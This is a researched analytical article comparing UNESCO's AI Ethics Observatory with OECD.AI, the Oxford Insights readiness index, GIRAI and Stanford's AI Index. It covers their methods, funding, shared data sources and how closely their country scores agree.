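# How UNESCO's AI Ethics Observatory compares with OECD.AI and other AI policy trackers

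## The five trackers and what each is for

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory (the Observatory) is UNESCO's public website on how countries govern artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, opened it in 2024 and uses it to publish country profiles, assessments of individual governments, and research by outside experts. Four other organisations produce comparable trackers. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income countries, runs OECD.AI. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index (the Oxford index). The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI). Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes an annual report, the AI Index.

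The trackers' names are easy to confuse. OECD.AI's full title is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, and since February 2026 it has contained an OECD.AI Index, which is different from Stanford's AI Index.

Most of what the five organisations publish is a repository, a diagnosis or a composite index. A repository collects policy documents so that readers can look up what a country has adopted, but it does not assess whether the policies are good or whether they are carried out. A diagnosis is an assessment that an outside body makes together with one government, ending in recommendations to that government. It can include detail that no international dataset holds, but diagnoses by different teams are hard to compare, and the government being assessed takes part in the work. A composite index puts many indicators for many countries on a common scale, then weights and combines them into a single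 score for each country. The scores make countries easy to compare, but they depend heavily on the choice of indicators and weights, which the score alone does not show.

### The Observatory and the UNESCO Recommendation

The Observatory is based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021. All 193 approved it, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The text sets out values, principles and policy actions for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its policy database, describes the text as voluntary. It covers 11 policy areas, including data policy, education, health and research, according to indicelatam.cl, the site of a Latin American AI index.

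UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is meant to help ministries decide where to start with the UNESCO Recommendation, a voluntary text with 11 policy areas. It uses a questionnaire and a round of national consultations to show where a country's laws and institutions fall short of the Recommendation. In a statement to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) called the RAM a "diagnostic tool" and said over 70 countries were using it.

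UNESCO launched the Observatory at its second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Brdo, Slovenia, on 5 and 6 February 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Slovenia Hosts 2nd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO developed the site with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory* names these partners and says the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported them. The ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) lists the Observatory under UNESCO's Sector for Social and Human Sciences, so UNESCO runs the project.

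UNESCO's Observatory has three main parts. The country profiles give a snapshot of AI in each country and work mostly as a repository. The RAM reports assess countries' readiness for AI, and Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal were the first to share theirs. The AI Ethics and Governance Lab, where experts post research, case studies and policy advice, is closer to a journal than to a tracker. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, also describes a page of global statistics on topics such as reported AI incidents, private investment and patents. The ITU lists the intended readers as policymakers, regulators, academics, companies and civil society.

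In Chile, for example, UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for a year on a RAM report to advise on updating the national AI policy. The assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and sharing, and that Chile had no policies on AI and the environment. Chile has since passed a cybersecurity law with a new national agency and relaunched its open data portal. UNESCO lists these as steps that followed the assessment, but that doesn't show that the assessment caused them, and some might well have happened anyway.

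Outside donors pay for much of this work. By UNESCO's account, the McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries over three rounds, and Japan has funded 24, with a focus on Africa and small island states. The European Commission supports a project in 18 countries. If those lists don't overlap, the three donors account for 57 of the 70-odd assessments. ITEdgeNews names a fourth backer, the Latin American development bank CAF.

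Donor money matters because the United States is about to leave UNESCO. It announced the withdrawal in July 2025, and Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* gives the effective date as 31 December 2026, so in early December 2026 it is still a member. The decision still stood on 30 September, when 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report on another American withdrawal, listed UNESCO among the bodies that the Trump administration had said it would quit.

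The United States supplies about 8% of UNESCO's budget. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the organisation had prepared for the loss and that other donations had offset the decline in American money. The withdrawal probably harms the Observatory only indirectly, since project grants fund so many of the assessments, though it may affect the staff who supervise them more directly. The withdrawal has little effect on the UNESCO Recommendation itself, because the United States, which had left under the first Trump administration and came back only in 2023, was not a member when the others adopted the text.

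### OECD.AI and its separate products

OECD.AI is also based on an intergovernmental text, and an older one. In May 2019, OECD countries adopted a Recommendation on AI containing ten principles, the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 drew its own AI principles from them a month later. Governments updated the OECD AI Principles in May 2024 to account for new technology. Five of the ten are recommendations to policymakers, and these matter most for tracking because they concern actions a government can take or fail to take.

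OECD.AI went live on 27 February 2020. The OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies* describes its purpose as helping countries "enable, nurture and monitor" trustworthy AI. The OECD placed it in its directorate for science, technology and innovation. Since July 2024 it has also served the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's and had 46 members by February 2026. The site has gradually added products, and people who cite "OECD.AI" can mean any of five.

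The oldest is the policy database, now called the Policy Navigator, which the OECD built with the European Commission. Governments and other contributors add and update its entries. The live data section has charts and statistics on AI from the OECD and its partners. Readers can look up a country in either one.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes a fourth form, a running log of events in which AI caused harm or could have done so. Software compiles it from news coverage, and the supplier of the news data processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Because the log depends on what journalists write about, a country with a busy English-language press may appear to have more AI incidents than a country without one. The OECD asks readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

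The OECD.AI Index is a composite index that the OECD published in February 2026 and intends to update every year. It has five components, one for each of the OECD's five recommendations to policymakers, and so far covers only OECD members. The OECD states that the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and that it does not measure overall AI readiness or digital maturity. It will be hard to stop people from using it as a ranking, since the same page offers systematic comparison across countries and anyone can sort the scores. The disclaimer about readiness is more useful, because a low score means that a member has done less, on the available indicators, to carry out the OECD's Recommendation, and that country may not be behind in AI. The McGovern Foundation supported the development of the index and the incidents monitor.

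The newest product is the AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD presented in June 2026 and still labels a beta version. An official fills in a survey about the country's AI policies and gets back priorities and examples of what other governments have done. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* says the toolkit does not "evaluate, score, or rank countries". In effect, it is a self-assessment for ministries, combined with the repository. According to the toolkit's design documentation, existing diagnostic tools are often too general to act on or take too many resources to complete. The documentation doesn't name these tools, but the OECD presumably had in mind assessments such as the RAM, which can take a government a year.

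### The Oxford index, GIRAI and Stanford's two products

No government body runs the remaining three trackers.

Oxford Insights has published its index since 2017. The eighth edition, dated 2025, came out in December 2025, and a corrected version replaced it in January 2026. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote it for governments that want recommendations, and they credit no outside funder. The firm's chief executive says in the report that the team has supported many governments in their work on AI, so Oxford Insights ranks some of its clients, or possible clients. This is not evidence of bias, but neither UNESCO nor the OECD has quite the same commercial interest.

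Until the 2024 edition, the index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition has a new question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the change. Public services are only one way AI benefits people, and a government can also buy, promote or regulate AI in the wider economy. Good outcomes are not inevitable, so the index should take into account how a government handles harms. And governments were already reading the index as general advice on AI.

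The reasons for the change are sensible, but results from before and after it are not directly comparable. China rose from 23rd in the 2024 edition to 8th in 2025, which Iida and colleagues attribute to growing evidence of what China can do. Some of the rise may come from the new question, which gives more weight to a country's AI industry and infrastructure.

GIRAI is younger, with a first edition launched in June 2024. That edition had money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Global Affairs Canada and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), as well as French support, according to IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. The second edition appeared on 8 July 2026. Its main funders were IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and USAID is no longer listed as a funder.

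The Global Center on AI Governance describes GIRAI as "a research and advocacy initiative" in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which announced the index's second edition. The Center wants governments to adopt binding protections and hopes civil society groups will use the results to press for them. It built the index by turning existing commitments, including the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles, into indicators. GIRAI is a composite index with a ranking, but it is also partly a repository because the Center planned to release the underlying evidence as open data, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

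Stanford's AI Index grew out of the university's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has chapters on research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Despite its name, it is a statistical report and gives no country an overall score. A country's "rank in the Stanford index" almost certainly comes from the Vibrancy Tool, a separate Stanford product that combines measures of AI activity into a ranking of countries.

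| Tracker | Operator | Standard | Question | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | UNESCO, with the ITU and the Alan Turing Institute | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Is this country ready to apply the UNESCO Recommendation? | Country profiles, RAM reports, expert research |
| OECD.AI | OECD | OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024) | What are governments doing about AI? For the OECD.AI Index: how far do members implement the OECD's Recommendation? | Policy database, live data, incidents monitor, OECD.AI Index, AI Policy Toolkit |
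| Oxford index | Oxford Insights | The firm's own framework | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | Composite index with ranking |
| GIRAI | Global Center on AI Governance | Human rights, by way of UNESCO, OECD and other commitments | Do governments protect human rights as AI spreads? | Composite index with ranking, open evidence |
| AI Index and Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | None | What is happening in AI, and where? | Annual report; separate country ranking |

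### How the questions differ

"Readiness" is the term most likely to mislead, because UNESCO and Oxford Insights define it differently. UNESCO considers a country ready when its laws, institutions and skills would let it apply an ethical standard. Oxford Insights considers a government ready when it can use AI to benefit the public, which requires computing power, data and a working AI industry as well as rules. A country with large data centres but no law on automated decisions could look strong by Oxford Insights' definition and weak by UNESCO's. The definitions have overlapped more since 2025, when governance and resilience became separate parts of the Oxford framework, but they are still quite different.

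UNESCO and the OECD each measure countries against a text that their own members negotiated. A government can hardly object to a standard it has signed, but neither the RAM nor the OECD.AI Index can show whether that standard is the right one. A country that governs AI well in ways the text doesn't cover may also get little credit for it.

The Global Center on AI Governance draws on both texts for its index, GIRAI, but also looks at whether governments have acted on their commitments. A strategy document that would count as progress in a repository counts for less in GIRAI if nobody has acted on it. In the 2026 edition, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active. They also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. Even so, most of what GIRAI measures is what governments have written down and set up. A country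 score cannot show whether a person wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm can get the decision reversed.

Stanford HAI does not set a standard for countries to meet. Its report can show that investment or the number of AI laws has risen, but HAI does not judge whether that is good. Its Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by how much AI activity they have, so a high rank does not show that a government handles AI responsibly.

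## How each tracker gathers evidence and scores it

### The RAM and the case of Chile

A RAM assessment can start with a request from a government or a proposal from UNESCO's own offices. According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the manual for the process, UNESCO then seeks backing from senior politicians so that officials will cooperate, and sets up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support.

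The questionnaire has five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. One legal question is "Does the AI strategy or equivalent include budgetary allocations for the measures it recommends?" Under the social and cultural dimension, the team reports whether there is online material for training AI systems in the country's indigenous languages. Other items are numbers, such as the distance to the closest data centre or the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top competitors on a data science website) per capita. Most questions about laws and policies have a follow-up on whether anyone has assessed how well the measure works. These follow-ups are probably the most useful part, since many governments have AI policies that nobody has evaluated.

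There is no formula for turning the answers into a score. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, though it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics. Teams take many of the numbers from public datasets. If a dataset leaves their country out, they may use local figures that are not fully comparable. UNESCO accepts that some questions will go unanswered.

This freedom is one reason why RAM reports are hard to compare. For example, one item is the country's score on a cybersecurity index, with a link to an index by Comparitech, a consumer technology website. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) instead gives Chile's place in the ITU's index (74th). Anyone comparing Chile with a country whose team used the Comparitech index would be comparing two different measures.

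Chile was the first country to finish. Foresight, a Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO, did the work with the science ministry, according to indicelatam.cl. Ten ministries and government offices supplied information for the questionnaire. In June and July 2023 the organisers held discussions on six themes, including work, democracy and the environment. More than 200 people took part across six regions, and over 100 more joined online. The consultants then drafted a report that ended with recommendations on regulation, institutions and skills. For instance, they advised the government to speed up a new data protection law and help municipalities write their own AI strategies.

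The science ministry was a partner in the assessment and also owned the policy being assessed. Foresight Consulting (2024) later described what the consultants gained from this arrangement. Busy officials told them little when approached one at a time, but were eager to describe their work on AI when the consultants met them as a group and avoided any talk of evaluation. The consultants joked that officials would do this "even if they are not" using any AI. They also learned that ministries already combining databases to run welfare programmes were better prepared than the rest, which would have been hard for an outsider to find out from public documents.

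But officials who are keen to share their achievements are less reliable about their failures. The public consultations don't fully correct for this because participants typically select themselves, as Foresight Consulting noted. Foresight also warned that governments may resist an assessment when they expect to do badly, and said the Chilean ministry cooperated because it wanted to update the national AI policy.

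The report on Chile is critical in places. The consultants listed eight shortcomings in the 1999 data protection law and found that nobody had to tell citizens when they were dealing with an AI system. But the government already agreed with much of the criticism. A bill to update the law was close to final approval in Congress, and the government had planned the new open data portal before the report came out, although UNESCO counts it among the steps that followed the assessment. A ministry that wants change has good reason to help an assessor who is likely to recommend it. It is harder to know whether a RAM report would include a finding that embarrassed its sponsor. For a government that wants advice, the access is probably worth this loss of independence, but an assessment made this way would be a poor basis for a ranking.

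### OECD.AI's database, index and toolkit

The OECD also depends on governments for its policy database. Government-appointed officials, called national contact points, send policies to the Policy Navigator, where new entries appear immediately. The OECD says that its analysts and the contact points review the entries, and that the contact points validate their data twice a year. It does not check whether a policy works. When the OECD released the AI Policy Toolkit in 2026, the database held 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions.

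The number of entries for a country is weak evidence of how much its government is doing, because a policy gets into the OECD's database only if somebody submits it. A country with a conscientious official can look more active than one without. Before the toolkit's release, the OECD had to spend a period finding and uploading missing initiatives.

The OECD.AI Index takes more processing. It combines 28 indicators in five components: research investment, the wider conditions for AI, governance, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Following the usual steps for a composite index, staff make the data consistent, estimate missing values, put every indicator on a common scale, and then weight and combine them (OECD, 2026).

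Estimates for missing values (imputation) need some care because each component has fewer than six indicators on average. Suppose, for illustration, that all indicators within a component have equal weight, and so do the five components. If a component has five indicators on a scale of 0 to 100 and the estimate for one is 30 points too high, the component score will be 6 points too high and the country's total 1.2 points too high. That could change the country's rank among those with similar scores. The OECD tested how sensitive its results were to choices of method, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts.

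The governments that the index measures also had a say in its design. An expert group with members from the OECD's working party on AI governance, Stanford HAI and the index's funder, the McGovern Foundation, met eight times over two years. According to the OECD, staff presented the method and results to the working party five times. This probably made governments more willing to accept the index. It could also have discouraged indicators on which many of them would do badly, though there is no evidence that it did. The OECD says that the index is not a ranking and that its scores are not an absolute measure of implementation, so a score of 70 does not mean that a country has carried out 70% of the OECD's Recommendation.

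The AI Policy Toolkit is the OECD's nearest equivalent to the RAM, but it needs no outside assessor. Officials choose from six policy areas, such as data governance or human capital, and mark each policy option as "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". The OECD avoided numerical answers because they might look like a score. Software then searches the Policy Navigator and OECD publications for examples from other countries, preferably in the same region. Three language models check whether each example is relevant, and analysts review the doubtful ones. The OECD has not yet calibrated these models against a fixed set of human judgements.

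Since "no" and "don't know" are the same answer, an official who knows little about another ministry's work can report a gap that doesn't exist. The OECD also left out of the toolkit's first version any policy priority for which it had no examples, so a ministry can't use the toolkit to discover that it lacks a policy in one of those areas. The toolkit is much quicker than the RAM, and a team can finish part of it in one session, but it has no consultant who might question the ministry's answers and no public report that critics could use.

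### The Oxford index and its weights

Oxford Insights can score a government without its cooperation. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues assessed 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars. The pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (roughly, the AI industry and the spread of its products), and resilience to the social, economic and security problems AI may cause. The report credits 15 researchers.

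Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts most AI indexes into two groups, one covering economic and technical preparedness and the other covering governance, ethics and democratic values. The Oxford index now has pillars of both kinds, so its weights determine how much a data centre counts relative to a legal safeguard.

Oxford Insights weighted its three pillars equally in the 2024 edition, but Türkiye's results suggest that it did not do so with the six pillars of 2025. *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking* (Shiraliyeva, 2026) reported the country's six pillar scores and its overall score of 58.10, which put it 48th. Equal weights would have given Türkiye 61.25, or 59.69 with a geometric mean, which some index makers use to penalise uneven performance.

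Oxford Insights must therefore have given more weight, on balance, to the pillars on which Türkiye did worse. Nobody can work out the exact weights from one country, because many combinations fit. The last two columns of this table show two invented sets of weights that both produce the published score.

| Pillar | Türkiye, 2025 edition | Equal weights | Invented weights A | Invented weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
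| Policy capacity | 77.00 | 16.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Governance | 68.18 | 16.7% | 15% | 15% |
| AI infrastructure | 51.08 | 16.7% | 20% | 25% |
| Public sector adoption | 77.59 | 16.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Development and diffusion | 42.70 | 16.7% | 25% | 25% |
| Resilience | 50.93 | 16.7% | 15% | 10% |
| **Overall** | **58.10** | **61.25** | **58.10** | **58.10** |

Türkiye scored 77.00 for policy capacity, which Iida and colleagues define as the ability to design and implement effective AI policies. Yet Shiraliyeva also reported that national commitments from several years ago remain unfulfilled. Governments may earn points on this pillar more for publishing plans than for carrying them out, although one country is limited evidence.

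Iida and colleagues say China's score is probably too low. The Chinese government discloses little about its projects, researchers have limited access to data on how organisations use AI there, and the country's technology companies work largely apart from Western platforms. Any index that depends on public evidence will tend to underrate a secretive government, unless it is hiding failures.

China's rank also depends on the version of the 2025 report. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) gave the December results, in which China was sixth with 75.55 points. Oxford Insights' January 2026 revision moved China to eighth. In its replacement notice at the front of the new version, the firm does not say what it changed. December's news stories are still online with the old ranks, so anyone who quotes a 2025 rank should name the version.

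### GIRAI's local experts

For the 2026 edition of GIRAI, the Global Center on AI Governance relied on one local expert in each country to gather evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. The Center organised this evidence into three pillars and five dimensions.

A local expert can read documents in the national language and knows which agencies to look at, which is an advantage over a small team in one office. But a difference between two countries' scores may partly be a difference between their experts, since one may search harder or be stricter about what counts as evidence. The usual way to measure this is to have two people assess the same country separately and see how often they agree, which isn't possible with one expert per country. Reviewers can check the documents an expert sends in, but they will find it much harder to notice one the expert missed.

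The Center published the results in July 2026, more than nine months after the evidence period ended, so a law from late 2025 does not count toward a country's score in this edition.

The main change from the 2024 edition is that the Center now records whether a framework is implemented separately from whether it exists. If two countries have identical rules on automated decisions in welfare, but one has set up an office to enforce them and the other has done nothing, the researchers can now record the difference. This is closer to what people affected by AI would want to know, but implementation is harder to see from outside than a published law. A government that enforces its rules without publishing much about it may get no credit, so the finding that 55% of active frameworks had evidence of implementation could understate how many are implemented.

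### Stanford's counts and ranking

Much of the policy chapter of Stanford's AI Index consists of counts. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that the number of countries with formal AI strategies is still growing, especially among lower-income economies. A count of strategies is easy to check, but it gives Chile's 2021 strategy, which had 185 initiatives and a budget of about US$32 million, the same weight as a strategy with no funding.

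In past editions, Stanford's researchers have counted AI laws by searching legislatures' records for passed bills that mention "artificial intelligence". A budget law that mentions AI once counts as much as a law that regulates it in detail. Rules that a government makes without the legislature don't count, so the guidelines for buying AI systems that a Chilean government agency issued in 2022 would not appear. Digital Today reports that South Korea passed 17 AI-related bills between 2016 and 2025, the second most in the G20. That count is some indication of how often South Korean legislators deal with AI, but very little indication of how strictly they regulate it.

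Readers can also mistake what the numbers refer to. For the 2023 edition, researchers searched the records of 127 countries and found that 31 had passed at least one AI-related law. indicelatam.cl wrongly cites that edition for the claim that 127 countries have such a law.

The Vibrancy Tool combines its data into a score. The version described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) uses public data on 36 countries for 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. A panel of experts from the AI Index set the weights for both the indicators and the pillars. With those weights, the United States came first for 2023 by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom. The weights are a matter of judgement, because no statistical test can determine how many research papers are worth one large AI model. Users can also compare countries by activity per person, which helps small ones such as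 Singapore. A rank from the tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is for total activity or activity per person.

### Comparing one year with another

Changes of method make it risky to assume that a new rank reflects a change in the country. The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea had fallen from third in the 2024 Oxford index to eighth in the December 2025 version, and attributed the fall to weak infrastructure and China's progress. That may be partly right, but the new method may also account for some of the fall, as it may for some of China's rise. South Korea could have lost places without getting worse at anything. To separate the effect of the new method from real changes, someone would have to score the 2024 evidence by the 2025 method.

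The OECD did something similar when it introduced its method, calculating the index for both 2023 and 2024, so those two years should be more comparable than two editions of the Oxford index. It still advises caution when comparing years, because later updates may change the indicators and data. GIRAI has the same problem as the Oxford index, because its 2026 results reflect a distinction between existence and implementation that the Center did not make in 2024.

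UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) has no scores to compare. Governments can ask UNESCO to assess them again, and UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round for that purpose. UNESCO also plans to revise the method with countries that have completed an assessment, so a second questionnaire for Chile may not match the first. The consultants could still check which of the 2023 recommendations Chile's government had carried out.

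## What the trackers take from one another, and whether their results agree

Much of the trackers' evidence is second-hand, and some of it comes from other trackers. If Oxford Insights and a UNESCO consultant both looked up a country's policies on OECD.AI, their agreement about that country is weaker evidence than it would be if each had searched separately.

### Data

| Data from | Used in | What the data cover |
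|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI | RAM questionnaire (2023) | Policies, AI publications, patents, software contributions |
| OECD.AI | Oxford index (2024) | National AI strategies |
| OECD.AI | AI Index (2026) | AI incidents in the news |
| AI Index and Vibrancy Tool | RAM questionnaire (2023) | AI job vacancies, skills and talent |
| GIRAI (2024) | Oxford index (2024) | Governments' digital capacity |
| GIRAI (2024) | AI Index (2026) | Privacy, bias, gender equality, cultural and linguistic diversity |
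| UNESCO | AI Index (2026) | Which countries have begun or finished a RAM assessment |
| UNESCO | OECD.AI policy database (2026) | The RAM report on Cambodia |

Other trackers draw on OECD.AI the most. In the RAM manual, UNESCO recommends it for policy questions in general. When the manual came out, the OECD's database held just over 800 initiatives, about a third of what it holds now, so the first national teams had much less to draw on.

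UNESCO also sends the teams to Stanford's data for three labour market figures. One is the concentration of AI talent, the share of a country's LinkedIn members who have AI skills or AI jobs. When a RAM report gives this figure, it is repeating LinkedIn data obtained through Stanford, and the figure means little in a country where few engineers use LinkedIn.

UCLA's *Data Critique*, a review of the 2024 Oxford dataset, lists where Oxford Insights got its data. Oxford Insights used OECD.AI and a policy portal run by the UN's disarmament research institute for national strategies, and GIRAI was one of its five sources for digital capacity. Because Oxford Insights weighted everything equally that year, digital capacity, one of four dimensions in the government pillar, made up 8.3% of the total score. If each of the five sources supplied one indicator, GIRAI's data accounted for only about 1.7%.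 These shares don't apply to the 2025 edition, because Oxford Insights added to the 40 indicators and regrouped them.

Oxford Insights and UNESCO's national teams also share sources outside the five trackers. Both used the Global Data Barometer, the Inclusive Internet Index, the World Bank's data on government technology and the UN's survey of online public services.

The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes data from three of the other trackers. Its main source on incidents is a separate database in which human editors check each case. That database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The chapter also charts incidents from the OECD's automated monitor, which found 435 in January 2026 alone. Both series rise steeply, but their levels are too different for the two to be combined.

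Stanford HAI's 2026 report also maps countries' GIRAI scores on four topics. The scores come from the 2024 edition of GIRAI, for which 138 local researchers answered a questionnaire between November 2023 and February 2024. The maps therefore show conditions from about two years before the report.

Data also goes from UNESCO to the OECD. In May 2026, Cambodia's contact point added the country's RAM report to the OECD's policy database, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). According to the entry, Cambodia does not yet have a finished national AI strategy. Anyone who counts the database's entries will count this report as a Cambodian initiative, even though it lists what the country lacks.

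There is less evidence that UNESCO and the G20 use the Oxford index as a key benchmark, as Oxford Insights advertises. Iida and colleagues make this claim, but their introduction gives no example. The RAM manual lists dozens of datasets but not the Oxford index. The G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which UNESCO helped write, names the OECD, the ITU and the World Bank as sources of statistics. The Oxford index isn't part of UNESCO's method, though UNESCO's consultants may well quote it in individual country reports.

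### Standards, people and money

Of the trackers, GIRAI combines the UNESCO and OECD standards most directly. For example, its 2024 privacy indicators are based on sources that include the UNESCO Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles and two human rights texts. Stanford HAI also cites the Recommendation and the Principles when it defines terms such as fairness and transparency.

Sharing a standard is less of a problem than sharing data, because GIRAI's experts and the OECD's statisticians can start from the same principle and still collect separate evidence about a country. But several trackers are likely to miss the same topic if neither UNESCO's nor the OECD's members included it in their standards.

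Some people and institutions also work on more than one project. Besides Stanford HAI, the expert group for the OECD.AI Index included Oxford's Saïd Business School, which is separate from Oxford Insights. In its technical paper on the index, the OECD thanks Alexandre Barbosa of CETIC, a Brazilian research centre on information technology, who also worked on the G20 toolkit with UNESCO. Sally Radwan sits on Oxford Insights' advisory council and is a trustee of the Alan Turing Institute, UNESCO's partner in the Observatory. Few people know how to measure AI policy, so some overlap is hard to avoid. It probably makes the trackers' methods more alike, but there is no sign that anyone used a role in one project to influence the results of another.

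The projects' main shared funder is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It has supported the OECD.AI Index and helped pay for UNESCO's report on India, which CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes. If the foundation stopped funding the measurement of AI governance, both UNESCO and the OECD would have to replace that money.

GIRAI scores countries on what their governments do, but it depends partly on funding from agencies of the Canadian and British governments.

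### What UNESCO and the OECD do together

In 2021 UNESCO, the OECD and six other bodies, including the World Bank and the European Commission, launched the website GlobalPolicy.AI. One partner, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, called it a "one-stop shop for data, research findings and good practices". The OECD's *GlobalPolicy.AI unites the work of eight international organisations on artificial intelligence* describes it more modestly, as a single access point to which the OECD contributes news and updates about its own work, including OECD.AI.

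Neither description mentions a shared database. The site appears to offer links and summaries, while UNESCO and the OECD each keep their own data and country profiles. The partners were still meeting in March 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of Globalpolicy* (2024).

The G20 toolkit is a better example of UNESCO and OECD material being combined. Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024, and its science ministry wrote the toolkit with UNESCO. They adapted the RAM questionnaire, invited G20 members and guest countries to answer it, and added statistics from the OECD and others. But the toolkit was a single report and did not connect the Observatory to OECD.AI.

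### How one gap can reach several trackers

In 2024, a researcher at Oxford Insights who checked OECD.AI would not have found a government's AI strategy if the government's contact point had never sent it to the OECD. The UN disarmament institute's portal might have listed it. If it was missing there too, and the country scored 0 instead of 100 for its national strategy, its total score would have been 8.3 points too low.

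The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati's working paper *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) compares seven AI indexes. It reprints Oxford scores in which only 6.3 points separate the United Kingdom, in 5th place, from Estonia, in 21st.

A RAM team or a GIRAI expert would probably catch this mistake, because people who work on AI in a country tend to know whether it has a strategy. They are less able to catch errors in statistics. If the OECD's count of AI publications misses journals in the national language, for example, a RAM team that copies the count will repeat the error.

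A mistake can also start with a local expert. If GIRAI's only researcher in a country overlooked a privacy rule in early 2024, the country would have looked weak in GIRAI that year and would look weak again on Stanford HAI's map in 2026. A reader might take the second result as confirmation of the first, but both would rest on the same researcher's observation.

Missing data can cause a similar problem. For most indicators in 2024, Oxford Insights replaced a missing value with the average for countries in the same region and income group. The estimate is reasonable, but it makes a country look like the others in that group, and the final score does not show which parts are estimates.

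### Levy Yeyati's correlations

Levy Yeyati used Pearson correlations to measure how closely the indexes agree. The correlation between two indexes is the covariance of their scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the countries' scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one index that a straight line based on the other accounts for.

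He began with five indexes: the Oxford index, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, a ranking by the British news company Tortoise Media, and the OECD's Going Digital data. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47, so a typical pair had about 22% of their variation in common. The correlations varied widely, from 0.93 for Oxford and the IMF to only 0.05 for Tortoise and Going Digital.

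He then added GIRAI and the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance in 40 countries using 43 indicators, according to *AGILE Index 2025* (2025). The average fell to 0.33. If that figure includes all 21 possible pairs, the 11 new ones average about 0.20.

Levy Yeyati concludes that the indexes don't agree, and that GIRAI in particular "barely correlates with the others". The only correlation he gives for GIRAI's overall score is −0.44, with the Vibrancy Tool. But the tables in his appendix, which compare parts of the indexes, make the claim about GIRAI hard to believe.

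| Part of GIRAI (2024) | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | Oxford index: governance and ethics | 0.79 |
| Responsible AI governance | IMF: regulation and ethics | 0.78 |
| Responsible AI governance | Tortoise: government strategy | 0.54 |
| Responsible AI capacities | Oxford index: digital capacity | 0.83 |
| Responsible AI capacities | Oxford index: infrastructure | 0.82 |
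| Responsible AI capacities | Vibrancy Tool: infrastructure | 0.37 |
| Non-state actors | Vibrancy Tool: education | 0.28 |

The main parts of GIRAI and the Oxford index agree so closely that their overall scores are almost certainly related. Levy Yeyati prints full scores for only five countries (China, Estonia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States). The correlation between the overall Oxford and GIRAI scores, calculated from these, is 0.76. Five countries are too few to prove much, but the figure is close to those in the table.

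Shared data probably explains little of the agreement. In 2024, Oxford Insights used GIRAI data for digital capacity, where the correlation is 0.83, but not for infrastructure, where the correlation is almost the same.

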